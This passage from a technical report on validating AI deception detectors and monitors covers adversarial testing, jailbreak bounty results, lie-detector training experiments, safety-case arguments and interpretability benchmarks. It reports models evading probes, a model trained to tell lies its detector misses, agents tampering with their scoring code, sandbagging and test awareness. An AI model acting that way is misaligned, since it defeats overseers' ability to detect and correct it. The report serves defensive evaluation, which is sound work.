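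Retesting quantised versions can be delayed, but it shouldn't be skipped. Duan's reassuring results for quantisation concern AUROC, and don't show whether a fixed threshold keeps its false-positive rate. Shire and Kim cite a study in which a probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights.

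## Testing robustness against adversaries

Unlike the updates and shifts in traffic considered so far, an adaptive adversary tries to defeat the monitor and changes its behaviour in response to it. Error rates measured on past data may therefore be a poor guide to how the monitor will perform. In a summary of its probe system, Anthropic argues that an attacker will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output. But in experiments, researchers have evaded detectors that read activations, so probes need adversarial tests too.

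### What a robustness claim must state

Testing a claim that a monitor is robust requires specifying who the adversary is, what they know, how much effort they may put in and what counts as success. Four kinds of adversary matter for oversight.

| Adversary | Knowledge and access to state | Effort to state | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Whether they know about the monitor and can see when it blocks them | Hours, attempts and tools | They get an answer that would help them do harm |
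| Training pressure | Whether the detector's scores affect the reward, directly or through people's labels | Amount of training | The bad behaviour continues but the detector stops firing |
| The monitored model | What it knows about the monitor, and whether it can recognise a test | Attempts by a red team acting for the model | It knowingly completes a harmful action without an alarm |
| Someone who can alter the tool | Access to the probe's weights, threshold and logs | How many people would have to cooperate | The monitor stops working and nobody notices |

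A user's attack should be judged by how useful the resulting answer is, because some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two attacks of the kind that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and the other cut it to 49%. An attacker who gets an answer from a weakened model may not have gained much, though the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could weaken the model less.

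Success is harder to define when the model itself is the adversary, because deception is hard to label. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on evaluating these classifiers, describes a clearer case in which agents tamper with the code that scores them and can later report that they knew this was against the instructions. Shah and colleagues describe a control evaluation in which a human red team plays the untrusted model and tries to cause harm despite the safeguards. The developer has to justify which models it trusts and what each team is allowed to do. The result also depends on the model being no better than the red team at evading the safeguards.

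A monitor can also fail without a hostile insider. Anthropic's researchers found during development that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, so the test has to cover the whole deployed system, not just the classifier.

### Why an average over old attacks is misleading

A monitor's average detection rate over a fixed set of attacks estimates how often it would catch an attacker who picked one of them at random, but a real attacker can look for the one that works. On Llama-3, MTK's detection rate averages 74% but is only 0.2% for the attack family it detects worst. The lower rate is the relevant one against an attacker who knows about that family.

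Attackers can also try again. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63%. Suspending an account at the first alarm would reduce that chance to 1% per account, so a robustness claim should include what happens after an alarm.

A monitor that does better than another on old attacks may not do better on new ones. The table gives the share of attacks missed by three of the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini.

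| Probe | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Window maximum | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Early AlphaEvolve design | 42.3% | 28.1% |

The probe that did best on known jailbreaks did worst on the new attacks. The second column doesn't show the worst case, because another model rewrote each attack just once, with no feedback from the probe. The researchers had tried a more elaborate method that used feedback, but it was not significantly better. A skilled person might still do better than either method.

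### Metrics for the worst case

Where there is a set of known attack families, an assessor can report the lowest TPR for any family at a fixed FPR:

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{worst}} = \min_k \text{TPR}_k \quad \text{at } \text{FPR} \le \alpha$$

When an assessor tests only a few attacks from each family, the lowest catch rate across families tends to understate the monitor's robustness. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attacks in each of 12 families, and the assessor tests 20 attacks from each. The lowest observed rate will typically be about 65%, purely by chance. The assessor should therefore retest the family with the lowest rate using new attacks. The lowest rate can also overstate robustness, because an untested family may be worse than all 12, and this problem is harder to fix.

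To test a tool against attacks that nobody has invented yet, the assessor has to pay experts to invent them and estimate the success rate as $s/H$, where $s$ is the number of successful attacks and $H$ is the hours the experts spent. Successes per hour are usually more informative than successes per attempt, because a script can make thousands of nearly identical attempts in an afternoon.

When the experts never succeed, the estimated rate is zero, but the upper confidence limit is not. If successes arrive at a constant rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in $H$ hours is $e^{-rH}$. Setting this to 5% gives

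$$r_{\text{upper}} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{H} \approx \frac{3}{H}$$

After 300 hours of attempts without a success, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one per 100 hours. The same reasoning gives the minimum number of calibration cases for a threshold. The limit applies only to attackers with skill, tools and access similar to those of the attackers tested. The calculation also assumes a constant success rate, which is generous because people learn from their failures.

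### How Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives most of the details needed to support a claim about users. Participants tried to make a protected Claude model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They received sample questions with the marking criteria and could earn up to $35,000. An answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many of the criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeded on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

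Anthropic ran this kind of test on four systems. The last-generation system used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The exchange classifier reads both together, and the two-stage system puts a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The production system, described earlier, uses a linear probe instead of the smaller classifier.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | 95% upper limit | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
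|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the production system's added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The production system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 a day if it receives a million. That rate is 87% lower than the one published for the first system. The reduction is smaller relative to the last-generation system in the table, and the two systems without probes refused slightly less often than the production system.

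The gain in robustness is less certain. The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single success, and its upper limit is above the previous generation's observed rate. If the two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The tests also differed between systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the first two systems and the last two, and the protected model was not the same throughout.

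Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. By the formula above, the rate of universal jailbreaks for attackers like these is below about one per 580 hours, at 95% confidence. That bound is useful if the attacker is one person working in the evenings. But 15 people working full time would spend 600 hours in a week, so the test can't rule out that such a team would find one every week.

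Tests of the two-stage system show why the attackers' skill matters. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's result was a poor guide to what those experts could do.

These tests also can't show how robust the probe would be alone. Anthropic tested it separately on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, where it did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Those attackers were targeting other systems, so this was another test on old attacks.

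### Why the Gemini result looks worse

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible. Anthropic measured something different, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with theirs.

The Gemini figures measure how many individual prompts got past a probe, whereas Anthropic counted strategies that worked on most of a set of questions, which are much harder for an attacker to find. A monitor could miss 42% of rewritten prompts even if no attacker had a strategy that worked on most questions. Anthropic's system also reads both the prompt and the answer, and it has a second stage. The subject matters too, because requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work.

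The results therefore don't show that Claude is better protected than Gemini. A comparison would require the same red team to attack both systems, with the same amount of time and the same definition of success.

### Training a model against a detector

A developer with a good lie detector may want to use it in training to penalise the answers it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) does this with probes for deception and sycophancy, to discourage models from exploiting flaws in how training scores them. Such training may improve the model, but it also rewards any bad behaviour the detector misses.

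Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured both effects in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe to recognise lies, then used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2.

With a probe that caught 57% of lies, a lie chosen at random would earn $0.43 \times 2 - 0.57 \times 1 = 0.29$ points on average, compared with 1 point for honesty. Yet after reinforcement learning, the model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of its answers scored below the probe's alarm threshold. The model had learned to tell the kind of lie that the probe missed, so the original TPR of 57% was far too high for the trained model.

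The trained model lied in only 8% of answers when the probe caught 95% of lies. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced lying. Training on fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts reduced it too, keeping it below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training against a detector can therefore produce an honest model, at least in this experiment with one dataset and small models. The rewards came from a fixed rule that favoured undetected lies, and real reviewers will be less consistent.

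Even when training a model against the detector works, a low score becomes weaker evidence that the model is honest. Before training, a dishonest model would probably have scored high. After training, a model that had learned to avoid detection would score low, as an honest model would. The developer needs some other way to tell them apart.

### What a held-out detector can fix

A held-out detector plays no part in training and serves only to check the result. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, gives a simple example. Suppose that 10% of a developer's ideas for training would produce an aligned model, and that a detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer holds the detector out and discards every model that fails, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is

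$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and a misaligned model can learn this easily, nearly every model will pass and the chance stays near 10%. MacDermott says this second figure is a judgement about how training behaves and doesn't follow from the mathematics. Cundy and Gleave's better results show it won't always hold.

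Holding out a detector can require several training runs. Only 18% of models would pass in this example, so the developer would need between five and six runs on average to get one that passes. If the detector is weak, passing it is also little evidence of alignment. For example, if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

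A reader of MacDermott's post objected that training ideas may tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance drops to 10% if the second model is the first to pass, and to about 1% if the third is. A developer who cites a pass should therefore say how many earlier models failed.

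The held-out detector must also fail in different cases from the one used in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that a held-out detector's value depends on how closely its failures correlate with those of the training detector, and that it doesn't help if both miss the same cases. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, guesses that after training a model against one fixed probe, a developer could probably train a new probe that works. He worries more about retraining the probe throughout the model's training, which might produce a model that no probe can read. He presents these as open questions, and doubts that current lie detectors are good enough to serve as a final check.

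Nanda also argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, so there is no reason in principle to rule out measures based on a model's internals. Another researcher replied that companies tend to assume a method is harmless until someone proves otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Both points seem right. Research on training with such measures is worthwhile, but a developer who wants to cite a detector as evidence should have to show that training didn't compromise it.

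Showing that a detector was kept out of training requires good records, because it can get in by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident with the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It warns that training can put pressure on a held-out signal in many ways, and that developers' own evaluations can then badly mislead them. An assessor should ask for a list of every signal that affected the reward or the choice of training data, including labels from people who could see the detector's scores.

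### Independent layers of defence

No single detector is likely to stop every adversary, which is the usual argument for using several layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if five independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, all five would fail together only once in ten billion times. It also warns that real safeguards may share causes of failure.

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit. If two layers each miss a share $p$ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

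$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both would miss 0.01% of attacks. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 0.31%, or 31 times as many.

Engineers can't assume that safeguards fail independently just because different people built them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which measures whether safeguards for AI agents fail together, cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. It also cites tests of a seven-layer jailbreak defence that included two probes, though the tests covered only one model and one adaptive adversary.

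Layers are less likely to fail together if they rely on different evidence. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that reading a model's written reasoning works best for harms that require complex reasoning and will miss harms that don't. A probe might catch some of the harms it misses. The evidence that Anthropic's probe complements its external classifier again comes from old attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for the cases that both miss.

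An assessor should have the red team attack all the layers together, and record which layers raised an alarm on each attempt. If one layer never catches anything that the others miss, the developer shouldn't count it as an additional defence.

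## Using the results as evidence in a safety case

The tests described so far produce figures, such as a detection rate for one kind of lie. A developer who relies on those figures in a deployment decision also has to explain why they are evidence that the model is safe enough. In a safety case, the developer writes that explanation down so that others can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 and that others, including carmakers and healthcare providers, have since taken it up.

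### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector catches at least 95% of false denials". Evidence is something people can check, such as test results or logs. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise an outline of a safety case in which evidence sits directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument, a reader can't tell why good results on some attacks would rule out others.

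A defeater is a doubt that would undermine one of these steps if it were true. Someone might find a transcript in which the model lied, which would contradict the claim. The test labels might be wrong, which would make the evidence unreliable. Or the lies in the test might be unlike the lies that matter, so that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. A developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, or change the system or the claim so that the doubt no longer applies.

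Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that outsiders also search for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. It suggests prioritizing defeaters by how much damage each would do to the argument, how likely it is to be true, and how much work it would take to resolve.

### A worked fragment

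Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model is not deceiving its evaluators, and has a probe for deception. The simplest argument has two supporting claims:

- **Top claim:** The model is not deceiving its evaluators.
- **Supporting claim:** If it were, the detector would have fired.
- **Supporting claim:** The detector ran on every evaluation transcript and did not fire.

The top claim follows if both supporting claims are true, but the detector will almost certainly flag some transcripts. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest model would trigger about 50 false alarms in 5,000 transcripts. The developer then has to investigate each alarm and argue that it has an innocent explanation, which requires judging what the model believed and intended.

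monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose similar claims for the monitors that watch AI agents inside a developer. One is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment if it occurred, and another is that they cover every internal use. Independent evaluators working inside the company would test both.

Most of the doubt concerns whether the detector would have fired. The table lists the main defeaters of the whole fragment.

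| Defeater | Test result that helps answer it | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| The test cases were not really deception | The detector separates models that give the same denial but hold different beliefs | Whether a lie that serves the model's own goals looks like one that researchers trained into it |
| The detector misses whole kinds of deception | Detection rate for each kind at the threshold in use | Every kind that nobody has tested |
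| The evaluation transcripts differ from the test data | Detection rates on kinds of input left out of training, at the lengths found in the evaluation | Differences that nobody anticipated |
| Developers updated the model after testing the detector | A retest on the exact version under evaluation, with fresh labels for its answers | Every later version |
| The model has learned to avoid the detector | Training records that show no influence from the detector, and attempts at evasion by a red team | A model that is better at evasion than the red team |
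| The detector did not run on everything | Logs that contain a score for every transcript | Anything the developer doesn't record |
| Investigators dismissed a real alarm | The share of planted lies that investigators recognise without knowing which are planted | Real lies with a more convincing innocent explanation |

Even a detector that misses most lies can support the developer's case, because a model that deceives its evaluators will probably do so more than once, and the detector has to catch only one of the lies. With a true-positive rate of 40% and independent misses, a detector would flag at least one of ten lies 99.4% of the time. However, a model that lies for one reason may keep telling the kind of lie that the detector misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught only 2% of one model's false denials to free users. At that rate, it would flag at least one of ten lies only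 18% of the time, even if the misses were independent.

### How much testing a numerical claim needs

A developer may want to quantify the claim that the detector would have fired. If the detector catches every one of about 3,000 independent target cases, the results support a miss rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. The same rule gives the minimum number of calibration cases for a threshold. Each miss increases the number of cases needed.

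| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

A detector also needs a true miss rate well below the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

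Independent cases are much harder to collect in the thousands than transcripts, of which Hollinsworth and colleagues used more than 160,000 to train their probes. Lies that one model tells about one hidden goal aren't independent, because they share that goal and the training that produced it. For some claims, evaluators should therefore count models rather than transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals, and their probe did poorly on one. Even a perfect record on all eight would show only that the detector misses fewer than about 31% of such models.

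These limits hold only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose 5% of real deception is of a kind the test did not include, and the detector misses all of it. The true miss rate is then at least 5%, which is 50 times the claimed limit, and adding more test cases of the old kinds would not reveal the problem.

### Confidence in the whole argument

The 95% in such a claim accounts only for random variation in which test cases were sampled. Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish the probability stated in a claim from the confidence people should have in the argument for it. They compare this confidence to the track record of a weather forecaster whose sunny forecasts are right 19 times out of 20.

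They tried to calculate confidence in a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging such cases. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. They suspect that developers would find this very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about uncertain future events.

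The deception fragment also has seven defeaters. If the developer is 95% confident of having answered each one, and the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole argument is $0.95^7$, or about 70%. Even if the doubts aren't independent, they total at most 35%, so confidence is at least 65%.

A developer can strengthen a safety case by supporting the same claim with several arguments. If two arguments each have a 70% chance of being sound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 91%. The developer can also make a weaker claim, for example that the model did not tell certain kinds of lie in this evaluation. Such a claim would have fewer defeaters but would rule out less.

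### An outside review of a case based on behaviour

Developers more often support safety claims with behavioural tests, which have serious limits of their own. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. They claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its situation to cause such harm, and used tests on simplified tasks to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

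The reviewers asked whether each set of results was more likely if a given claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the abilities on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. They considered expressing these judgements as numbers but found the necessary probabilities too subjective.

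The reviewers gave several reasons for the gap. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. It was also unclear what tools and accumulated context the deployed system would have. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't provide enough assurance on their own for a deployment where failure could be severe.

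They also point out that such tests observe behaviour, while the claim is about abilities inside the model. Many of the same doubts apply to a probe, even though it reads the inside of the model, because researchers usually measure its error rates on cases labelled by what the model did.

DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers think a developer may leave a defeater open in a safety-critical case only after assessing the risk, communicating it and having it accepted. They add that the case should list the observations that would invalidate it, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case assumes are missing.

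The reviewers' counterexamples also show that proving a model isn't deceiving its evaluators would not prove that it is safe to give the model access to important systems, because serious failures can happen without deception. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes.

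The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in a real deployment decision or had published it only as research, and they held it to the stricter standard. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

Like Feakins and colleagues, this team objects to arguments that consider only the finished product. Engineers trust an aircraft partly because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in testing. For a deception detector, one such decision is not to use it when training the model.

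### Interpretability in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had organised its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The company bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

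Using several lines of argument is sensible, but they may share a weakness. If models recognise tests and behave better during them, both the current assessment and some of the reassuring experience with earlier models become less informative.

Anthropic used interpretability to address this doubt by inhibiting Claude Mythos Preview's evaluation-awareness vectors. The experiment was meant to help answer a defeater, not to supply the main evidence of safety. This use is more modest than the one in the worked fragment because the tool doesn't have to recognise every lie. But it depends on a similar claim, that the intervention would have exposed any hidden misbehaviour. A developer could test that claim by training a model to behave well only when it recognises a test, then checking whether the intervention brings out the bad behaviour.

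The doubt about evaluation awareness has become more pressing. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being tested could have reduced. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

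In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. But they considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

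That last doubt also threatens the worked fragment. Someone can believe that a model is probably safe while doubting that the tests would have shown it if the model were unsafe. Here the belief rests on the model's limited capabilities instead, so it will weaken as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that appear only in that version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

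Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards meeting that standard, but an outsider can check a judgement such as "somewhat unlikely" only if the company says which results would have changed it.

### How reliable interpretability could become

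Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The usual reasoning is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could produce whatever answers its evaluators wanted, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. If so, only a tool that reads those computations could show whether the model is aligned.

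Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on deception detectors with Smith and Chughtai, used to accept this argument and now rejects it. He agrees that behavioural tests are deeply flawed, but thinks the argument's proponents hold interpretability to a lower standard. Current tools miss features and leave errors, and researchers have no complete account of a model's computations to check the tools' results against. Models may also contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules that no tidy explanation captures. He finds it especially hard to see how anyone could prove a model has no mechanism for deception, since they would need to know how much of the model they had to understand.

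Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Supporting even the more limited claim that a detector misses fewer than 0.1% of lies requires about 3,000 independent cases. His main concern is superintelligent systems, and for them those cases would have to resemble deception by a system far more capable than the people designing the test.

He still considers interpretability worth investing in, for first filters that take few resources and as a safeguard that makes different mistakes from the others. Researchers can also use it to change whether a model represents its situation as a test, or to suggest explanations for strange behaviour that they then check by other means. He is more optimistic about using it to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is not.

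The earlier example of a tool with a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 1% illustrates this difference. The absence of an alarm only lowered the probability that the model was deceptive from 10% to about 6%, but an alarm would have raised it to about 82%.

Nanda's position better fits the evidence on current tools. No deception detector discussed so far has enough independent target cases to support a miss rate below 0.1%, and none can rule out untested kinds of deception. Amodei's hope concerns what better tools might achieve, which is harder to judge. Nanda is unsure how far his pessimism extends, because large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee.

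### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A sound safety case is of limited use if the person deciding on deployment doesn't understand it. Writing one used to be good evidence that somebody understood the system, but developers now work under greater time pressure and can use AI to generate convincing documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that developers document this understanding and let others assess it.

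The decision-maker has to understand the decision, why people have framed it that way, the system in its setting, and the justification for calling the system safe. A document called an Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding of these is sufficient. It covers whether the argument is coherent, whether evidence supports it, whether it fits with outside knowledge, and whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth for the decision. The simplifications in the deception fragment include assuming that the test cases are independent and that a single score measures "deception".

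The decision-maker also writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. They support this claim by showing that they can explain the material, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. For the deception fragment, an examiner might ask how fine-tuning the model the next day would affect the argument. Someone who understood the argument would answer that the detection rates would not count as evidence again until the developer had repeated the tests.

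Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent that might scheme. Working through the requirements led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which suggests the exercise is useful to the people who do it. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet studied whether those tests are practical or can distinguish someone who understands a safety case from someone who doesn't.

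## Comparing current benchmark suites with these requirements

Meeting all these requirements takes a lot of testing, so a developer might cite scores from an existing benchmark instead. Researchers have published several benchmark suites for interpretability methods, but they built most of them to compare methods rather than to determine whether a method is good enough to rely on. An assessor therefore has to work out which requirements the scores address and whether the scores are reliable.

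### SAEBench

SAEBench is for researchers who design sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These researchers had mostly judged new designs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues built the suite to test whether gains on that measure carry over to the tasks people want to use SAEs for. It runs eight automated tests on a trained SAE and is designed to finish within an hour or two.

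| Test | What happens | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations | The model predicts text almost as well as before |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a feature, then uses the description to predict which texts activate it | The predictions are right |
| Sparse probing | A probe reads only the few features most relevant to a concept | The probe recognises the concept |
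| Feature absorption | Researchers look for cases that a general feature misses because specific features have taken them over | Few such cases |
| RAVEL | An intervention changes one fact about, for example, a city | The other facts stay the same |
| Unlearning | An intervention suppresses features that fire on biology texts | The model fails hazardous biology questions but still answers others |
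| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | A probe learns professions from data in which profession and gender coincide, then researchers delete the gender features | The probe gets better at recognising professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Researchers delete the features for one class, such as one profession | Only the probe for that class gets worse |

Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, had slightly worse reconstruction than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight tests.

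Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000 improved reconstruction and the interpretability score, but it worsened feature absorption, slightly for Matryoshka SAEs and more for every other design. A developer who chose an SAE by its interpretability score might therefore pick a larger dictionary whose general features miss more cases.

SAEBench acknowledges its limits. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tests, which it keeps for variety. Most tests need concepts with reliable labels, and these concepts are a small fraction of what a model represents. SAEBench also advises against combining its eight scores into one, because the right weights depend on what the SAE is for.

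### RAVEL

The RAVEL test in SAEBench comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that represents one attribute of an entity and nothing else about it.

Suppose a researcher thinks certain features represent a city's continent. She runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", copies the values of those features into a run on "Paris is in the continent of", and checks whether the answer changes from Europe to Asia. She then makes the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French, because the features are supposed to represent only the continent.

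The cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes to the new value. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay as they were. The final score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}\right)$$

An average score of 0.5 is easy to get. Copying the whole activation from Tokyo to Paris would ideally change every attribute, for a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Copying nothing would give a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1.

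The dataset has nearly 7,000 entities of five types: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues hold back either a quarter of the entities or a quarter of the prompt wordings for the final test, so a method can't succeed by memorising them. The best method on Llama-2-7B learned its directions from labelled examples of what should change and what should not. A perfect score may be impossible because a model may not store two attributes separately, so a low score may reflect the model rather than the method.

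Safety cases also need this kind of evidence. For instance, if inhibiting a model's evaluation awareness also made the model less cautious, a rise in misbehaviour could come from either change.

### MIB

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to other tasks. It is for researchers who want to locate the mechanism behind a behaviour and confirm it by intervention. The tasks are arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers develop their methods on public data, then submit them for scoring on a private test set.

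One track is about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is supposed to be responsible for a behaviour. To test one, the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with values from a different prompt and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit that behaves like the whole model has $f = 1$. One of the two scores is the average distance of $f$ from 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. On the sentence-completion task in Llama-3.1-8B, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best methods scored 0.01. On the hardest science questions, the best method scored 0.18.

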